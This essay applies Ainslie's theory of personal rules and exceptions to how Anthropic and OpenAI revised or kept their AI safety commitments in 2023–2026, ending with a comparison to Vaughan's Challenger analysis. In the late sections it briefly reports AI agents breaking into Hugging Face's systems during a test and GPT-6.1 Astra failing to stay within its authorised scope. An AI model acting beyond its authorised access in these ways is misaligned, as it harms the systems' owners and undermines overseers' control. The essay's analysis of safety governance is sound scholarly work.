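A bright line such as total abstinence makes lapses rarer, but it may make each one more damaging. A man who has sworn off alcohol breaks his whole rule with one glass, whereas a man who exceeds a limit of two drinks breaks only a small part of his. One remedy is to write some exceptions into the rule beforehand.

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, described the other sort of exception in 1890. His drunkard always has a reason to drink: the brand is new to him and he ought to try it, or the drink is already poured and waste is a sin, or he needs it to sleep, or it is Christmas. James thought such a man could save himself only if he kept describing what he was doing correctly, as being a drunkard. Any one excuse might be sound, but he comes up with them while he wants the drink, and he will never run out.

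Choosing exceptions in advance filters out most of these. For the evening drinker, a clear day is worth 8. If he judges a drink on its own at eight in the evening, he prefers it to a clear day whenever it is worth more than 4. Five days ahead, the drink has to be worth more than 6.86, and thirty days ahead, more than 7.75. His ordinary whiskey is worth 5 and the drink at the wedding was worth 6, so he would have ruled out both, but he would have allowed a birthday drink worth 9. By deciding early, he allows himself roughly the exceptions he would still approve of afterwards.

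The exception also has to be recognisable to his later selves. If he drinks on his birthday because his rule permits it, he has no reason the next evening to revise his opinion of himself. He can't claim that it is his birthday again, but he can claim a hard day at work as often as he likes. Jewish law has an exception of this sort, since saving a life overrides the Sabbath prohibitions. Driving an injured neighbour to hospital on a Saturday doesn't make it easier for a man to excuse driving to the shops.

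Exceptions also need to be rare. Even if the drinker chose 60 festive evenings in advance and could recognise each of them, he would be drinking more than once a week, often enough to keep his craving alive. Ainslie thinks people don't have to settle every exception beforehand, so a smoker can propose a birthday cigarette on the day itself, provided that she can distinguish it from excuses that would come up too often. This is risky because the person judging the proposal is the one who wants the cigarette.

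A runner who stays indoors because of a storm also has a harmless excuse, as long as he doesn't start using drizzle as one. He may even feel a rush of pleasure, which Ainslie takes as a sign that he has been getting out of bed to follow a rule, not simply because he likes running.

The marketing researchers Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu tested a more flexible kind of planned exception in experiments published in 2017. In one experiment, people could earn a bonus for doing tedious online tasks on a required number of days in a week. One group had to do the tasks on all seven days and another on five. A third group had a goal of seven days but could skip two in an emergency, so they too could earn the bonus with five days' work. Yet 53 per cent of the third group reached their goal, compared with 26 per cent of the five-day group and 21 per cent of the strict seven-day group.

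Sharif and Shu explain that people are reluctant to use a reserve. People with a reserve keep aiming for seven days and save their allowed misses in case they need them later. People whose goal is only five days can tell themselves each morning that today may be one of their two days off. In later research on daily step targets, Sharif and Shu found that a reserve also helped people keep going after they had missed a day.

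These results fit the logic of precedents quite well. A person who uses a free miss has not broken the rule, and because she has only two, she can't excuse every bad day. The reserve has its own bright line after the second miss. But Sharif and Shu did not measure what people inferred about their own willpower, and dislike of spending something scarce could alone explain the results.

A reserve is also safer for some rules than for others. Skipping a day of tedious work doesn't make the next day's work more unpleasant, but a drink may revive a craving, as cigarettes did in Shadel and colleagues' experiment. Two permitted drinks a month might help someone who wants to cut down but could be dangerous for a recovering alcoholic.

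### What strict rules cost

In "The Downside of Willpower", a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie argues that personal rules do harm even when they work. One reason is that a choice that serves as a precedent may come to matter more for what it implies about later choices than for its own effects. For example, a runner with a sore knee goes out anyway because staying in would be his first missed day in two years. He took up running for his health, but he is now damaging his knee to protect the rule. Ainslie compares people who grow rigid as they accumulate commitments and failures to old bureaucracies.

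Strict rules also strengthen the motive for overlooking a lapse. A first cigarette is harder to overlook than a twelfth, but a smoker who has sworn never to smoke again has more to lose by admitting that she smoked one. She may decide that a few puffs on someone else's cigarette were not really smoking.

If the drinker decides that he can't resist alcohol at weddings, they become what Ainslie calls a "lapse district", after the vice districts where Victorian cities tolerated what they could not suppress. Ainslie gives the example of a student who means to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She might take this as a sign that she will fail again in class, that she will never overcome her shyness, or that she lacks courage altogether. To protect her confidence in the rest of her life, she decides that she can't talk in class. From then on she has no reason to try, because she has nothing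 to lose by staying silent.

The boundary of a lapse district is also a bright line, and the student may guard it as carefully as a teetotaller guards his. Another failed attempt to speak could weaken her courage in situations where she still has it. She may be wrong that she can't speak, but she won't find out because she avoids trying. The Sabbath smoker divides his week in a similar way. Each Sabbath gives him good evidence that he can go 25 hours without a cigarette and hardly miss it, yet he smokes again on Saturday night. Because he treats the Sabbath as separate, his weekday smoking doesn't undermine it, but the same separation seems to prevent his success on the Sabbath from helping him during the week.

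The last cost is that the rules that survive are those a person can tell whether he has kept, which may not be the ones that would do him most good. A miser could try to spend sensibly, but he would have to judge every purchase, and he doesn't trust his judgement when he wants something. He can always tell whether he has spent nothing. Similarly, a woman with anorexia might be much better off eating whatever keeps her healthy. But she can't read that amount off a scale, whereas she can check her weight to the nearest hundred grams and count the calories in an apple.

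A rule that is worth less when kept can still be the better choice, as the drinker's numbers show. Over ten nights, never drinking is worth 16.16 to him and drinking every night 14.64. A more flexible rule, to drink only when the occasion really deserves it, might be worth 17 if he kept it, but if he failed he would end up drinking every night. The flexible rule would then be the better bet only if he were more than 64 per cent sure he could keep it. A man who has often talked himself into drinking before will reasonably choose abstinence, although he will miss some evenings of drinking that he would have been glad to have.

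For the drinker this is a small loss, but the miser and the anorexic keep making their rules stricter. Bénabou and Tirole trace such compulsion to the fear of looking weak to oneself, and Ainslie adds that people can't tell from a countable rule when it has gone too far. A lower weight always looks like better self-control. Even if the woman realizes she is starving, each extra meal still resembles the lapses she has trained herself to refuse, and she has no equally clear number for distinguishing recovery from the start of losing control. This is Ainslie's interpretation of familiar patterns, not an experimental result, and some misers may simply enjoy having money. It does explain why telling such people to use more willpower would be bad advice.

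## When an AI company first waives its own safety line

Ainslie's theory concerns one person and his later selves, but companies also make rules that hardly anyone else enforces. Several AI companies have said in advance that they will stop, delay or restrict a model under certain conditions. The company that sets such a safety line usually also judges whether the conditions are met, and it can change the line. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The same year OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, built a model that reached the highest danger level in its own rules, and released it with restrictions.

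Applying the theory to these decisions is an analogy. The theory is based on experiments with people and animals, not companies, and the people who have argued publicly about the two decisions do not use it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, sorting models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 3, for example, covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make it hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before Anthropic could release it, expert testers had to try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release if its ability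 to build stronger models outran its ability to protect them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described this promise as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

Anthropic had also anticipated one excuse. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It would loosen its commitments substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then it would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. This was the safer kind of exception, chosen in advance and hard to confuse with ordinary commercial pressure.

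By May 2025 Anthropic had added a wider exception. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it still promised to pause training if it lacked the required security. But it said it might lower its requirements if another developer crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would also admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to regulate them.

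Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

| Situation | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
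|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent stopgaps; if they fail, withdraw or delete the model; pause training of equally capable ones | Publish the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them |
| A rival goes ahead without similar safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own requirements | No promise to delay |
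| Anthropic has a clear lead | Same promise to pause | Same promise to pause | Delay as needed, for as long as the lead lasts |

The promise to delay in the last row applies when no rival is close, and it covers only very powerful models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It has not promised to delay when a rival without strong safeguards is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by waiting.

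The new version also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. If the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those rivals already impose, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy. Williams and Freund call the revision the policy's most significant so far in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

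### The company's reasons and its critics' replies

In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped in 2023. A single company might also be unable to provide the protections needed for the most powerful models. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

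Anthropic also argued that if one developer pauses and its rivals do not, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

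Rivals' refusal to pause is a better reason for waiving a rule than the drinker's birthday. The drinker gets his clear day whether or not his neighbours drink, but the safety a company gains by pausing depends on its rivals. Suppose a company loses 10 units by pausing. The pause prevents harm worth 30 units if its rivals pause too, but only 4 if they carry on. Pausing alone therefore leaves the company 6 units worse off, or 60 if it does so for ten models in a row. Unlike the drinker's abstaining, a lone pause is a mistake even when the company considers it years ahead, so a rule would have no later benefit to protect.

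The calculation changes if other companies might follow the company's example. With the same invented numbers, pausing is worthwhile if there is more than a 23 per cent chance that they will (6/26). The company is then more like a player in Ainslie's game show, whose choice matters because later players see it. Critics of the new policy worry about this influence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

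The critics also dispute what the company had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, says that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". In a reply, a critic recalls that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in that way, and that he should hold the company to it.

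The defence fits the 2025 policy better than the original one. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in response to something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, a much narrower condition than competitors not having made a similar promise. But the critic's informants were wrong to compare the policy to Ulysses tied to the mast, because Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Trust, whereas Ulysses could not untie himself. The promise was always closer to a personal rule, although Anthropic had announced it publicly and encouraged people to rely on it.

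In 2023, from a distance, Anthropic considered the excuse that rivals were dangerous too and rejected it. In 2026, with much stronger models and more at stake commercially, it accepted a version of that excuse and dropped the line. Crossing discount curves would produce this pattern, in which preferences change as temptation gets closer. But Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to act by the time models became this capable, and it had since learned that they were not. Changing a plan because of new information, as when someone stops saving for a house because the builder has gone bankrupt, is not weakness of will.

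The timing is also ambiguous. Anthropic presents rewriting the policy before reaching the higher levels as a virtue, and choosing exceptions early helps a person avoid bad ones. It also refused to define those levels so loosely that it could easily comply, because this would have undermined the policy's spirit. That was more honest than a smoker's deciding that a few puffs were not really smoking. But the temptation was already close. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That threshold required safeguards the company could provide, but the next one required security against state-level thieves.

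### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI introduced its own safety lines in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. According to Fortune (2025), the company originally said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it replaced its four risk levels with two thresholds, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A group of senior safety staff reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Fortune reports that OpenAI also allowed itself to release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

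Two commentaries from the time found the new framework loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model, and that the standard for High models was so vague that it could apply to any level of danger. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* had understood Critical under the old scale to mean that OpenAI should stop training the model and perhaps delete it. Under the new scale, OpenAI could sell a Critical model if it judged the safeguards good enough.

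On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for computer security. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

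Agents based on a different unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In response, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

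On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, so it could release the model under its framework. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Other users would get a version with stricter safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these might also interrupt legitimate work.

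Under the rules in force, this was not a waiver. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical before the company was certain, restricted its development, strengthened the safeguards and assessed them before release. In *Path to Astra*, it did not rely on the exception for models that rivals have already released. Outsiders can't tell from the public documents whether all the work on Astra met the standard, but the documents contain no sign that OpenAI set the standard aside.

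It's harder to say what would have counted as breaking the rule. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other safeguards in case the model didn't refuse. But the company did not explain what result would have been too low, so it was deciding how much safety was enough when it already had a finished model to sell. A personal rule to drink only when it is "sufficiently safe" has a similar weakness, because the drinker can drink often without breaking it.

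If OpenAI did waive a line, it did so in April 2025, when it dropped its medium-risk limit and left open the possibility of releasing more dangerous models. Even this is uncertain, because the first framework distinguished a model's risk before safeguards from its risk after them. OpenAI might have rated Astra with strong safeguards lower than its raw abilities suggest.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting its framework in August because its models were approaching the limits described there. The rewrite could answer the objection from 2025 by making the requirements for Critical models more definite, but it could also let the company change the rules to match what it had just done.

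### Successive selves in a company

The table sets out how the parts of Ainslie's theory might correspond to a company's decisions.

| Part of the theory | The evening drinker | The AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller-sooner reward | Tonight's drink | A launch, the income from it, a lead over rivals |
| Larger-later reward | A clear day | Avoiding a catastrophe, keeping the public's trust |
| Successive selves | The same man on later evenings | The leaders who decide about each later model |
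| Precedent | Drinking tonight suggests he will drink tomorrow | Waiving one line suggests the company will waive the next |
| Plausible exception | It is his birthday | Rivals are going ahead, or the tests are unclear |

A company faces a series of similar choices because it builds one model after another. Each time, the launch is a few weeks away and the harm it might cause is distant and uncertain. The people who decide about next year's model can look up what the company did this year. If it kept to a safety line even when that was hard, they have reason to expect it to keep to the next one, but a waiver gives them reason to doubt that it will.

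If this reading is right, a first waiver would probably lead to others. Once leaders expect later safety lines to be waived, they gain less by delaying a launch to keep one, because it will probably be waived at the next launch anyway. The drinker faced the same problem after the wedding. Staff and outsiders would probably trust the remaining lines less. The company would probably also exempt the kind of case where it failed so that it could keep its rules elsewhere, like a person who creates a lapse district.

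### The record after the waivers

Anthropic had been making smaller changes well before February 2026. In October 2024 it admitted finishing one round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because rushed tests were of lower quality. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company published a respectable reason for each change. Someone who already believes the theory will see these reasons as good excuses, but the changes could equally come from a company writing rules for a technology that nobody understands yet and learning from using them.

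Anthropic issued four new versions of the policy in the 29 months up to and including the large revision, version 3.0, and another four in the four and a half months after it. The later versions did not all weaken the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it required public reports to show where it had removed material, but it also reduced who must see the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also revised its thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, saying the new ones would "better track" the threats it had in mind, which doesn't settle whether they became easier or harder to cross.

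Anthropic has also kept at least one of its new promises. It published its second risk report on 14 August, just within the six months the policy allowed after the first. Publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, though, so this is weak evidence about what the company would do if keeping a promise meant giving up a launch.

Trust in the remaining lines fell among some observers. Thezvi reports that many close followers of the company believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now thought no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. This fits the theory's second prediction, but these people are outsiders, and the mechanism depends on what the company's own leaders and staff expect of it. Finding that out would require asking them, ideally before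 and after the change, rather than guessing, since Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's subjects did not foresee their own loss of confidence.

The redrawn policy partly resembles a lapse district. Anthropic now describes its own plans as those it expects to achieve whatever others do, and has moved the protections it may be unable to provide alone into recommendations for the industry. It still promises to maintain the level 3 safeguards it already has. Many of the new obligations are easy to check, such as a report every six months or 200 readers for the full text. Ainslie would expect countable rules like these to survive. But a sensible manager would also promise only what the company can deliver and choose targets that people can verify, so the resemblance doesn't favour his explanation over the ordinary one.

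Both companies later held back some of their work, which is the strongest evidence against a general collapse. In a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had given up its general promise to pause six months earlier, but had clarified in April that the new policy left it free to do so. OpenAI's August pauses delayed a model it was about to sell. After another incident in September, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing further training and testing of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

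These decisions slowed the companies in a competitive market, which suggests that their safety rules had not collapsed, since a drinker whose rule had collapsed would not be turning down drinks. But most of the decisions followed security incidents that had already caused embarrassment or harm. The 2023 promise was to stop training when safeguards were inadequate, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. OpenAI's decision of 7 August comes closest to this, because the company restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

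The record of two companies over a few months can't test the theory, because a defender could explain either outcome. More exceptions would confirm it, and the pauses could be explained afterwards. A lapse sometimes frightens a person into being stricter, and a company might likewise want to prove that it could still stop. A fair test would state beforehand how much a waiver should change later decisions, and compare companies that waived a line with similar ones that faced the same pressure and didn't waive theirs.

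### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the drinker, who has one memory and one craving, a company has leaders, safety researchers, salespeople and investors who want different things at the same time. If those who want to launch win an argument against those who want to delay, the company may reverse its choice even though nobody's preferences have changed. A shift in power inside the company could explain this reversal without anyone discounting hyperbolically. There is also no direct evidence that companies discount this way. A firm that discounted exponentially could drop a promise simply because the cost of keeping it had risen.

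People also join and leave companies, so a new chief executive may not treat a predecessor's waiver as evidence about his own will, much as players in Ainslie's game can dismiss a defection by someone unusual. But companies keep written records, and anyone can compare successive versions of Anthropic's policy line by line. If a lapse does harm only when someone can recall or discover it, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, precedents should have more effect in companies than in people.

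Unlike most people who breach a personal rule, Anthropic announced its change, explained it and published the old texts beside the new one. Changing a rule openly differs from breaking it, because a company that follows the amended rule has shown that it will amend its rules when they become burdensome, not that it ignores them. That willingness to amend may matter just as much to someone relying on its next promise. How much trust the company should lose depends on whether it would have approved the reason for the change in advance. In 2023 Anthropic could have written that it would drop its promise if governments failed to act by a certain date. The original rule would then have allowed it to drop the promise for that reason.

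A company, unlike a solitary drinker, has regulators, customers, journalists and employees who can punish it for breaking a promise. As Anthropic points out, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, so safety lines are no longer entirely voluntary. A company also has rivals, which the drinker does not, and its waiver can make it harder for another company to hold its own line, even if each has perfect confidence in itself.

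These differences let a company hand part of the decision to someone else, which the drinker often cannot do. Anthropic's Trust, for example, can now approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, which gives an outside body a small but definite hold on the company. The Trust cannot use this power to stop a launch, and Anthropic's board could change the rule again. Still, this power is closer to a binding constraint than a promise to pause that only the company interprets.

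### Drift without a lapse

Organisations can also abandon a safety standard without anybody feeling that they have broken a rule. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. The shuttle was lost because the rubber rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had first found damage to such a ring after a flight in 1981, although the design was supposed to prevent any. They investigated, concluded that a margin of safety remained and let the flights continue. As more damaged rings came back from successful flights, engineers began to see the damage as normal.

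The evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, challenged their evidence, and the engineers' own managers withdrew the advice. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed their procedures, and each decision looked reasonable given the earlier ones. She disagreed with the many people who blamed managers for knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

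Her explanation also relies on precedents, but these work differently from Ainslie's. The drinker's lapse harms him by lowering his confidence, but the engineers did not think they had lapsed. Each safe flight made them more confident that the damage was acceptable, and this confidence put the crew in danger. Asking staff what they believe could therefore help tell the two processes apart. If an exception causes no visible harm, Ainslie's theory predicts that people inside the company will doubt its remaining lines, while Vaughan's predicts they will think the old line was too cautious.

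Some features of the AI cases fit Vaughan's account better. Anthropic's thresholds became harder to apply as its models improved, and the company came to rely on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". A standard can slip in such conditions even when everyone is trying to apply it honestly. OpenAI's requirement of sufficient safeguards could slip in the same way. If Astra causes no serious harm, its safeguards may become the normal standard for later Critical models, whether or not those safeguards prevented any harm.

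Other features do not fit. At the meeting before the Challenger launch, the engineers in effect had to prove that flying was unsafe. Both AI companies put the burden of proof on the case for safety, at least in the decisions they have described. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards although it was unsure that its models needed them, and OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical before it had reached a firm conclusion. The pauses after the incidents also show that people took the warnings seriously.

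But NASA's engineers had also taken the first damaged ring seriously. In Vaughan's account, the standard slipped over several years as investigations kept ending with permission to fly. A company's response to a third or fourth similar incident would be a better indication than any one pause. It could demand more evidence of safety before resuming, or accept the explanation it accepted before.
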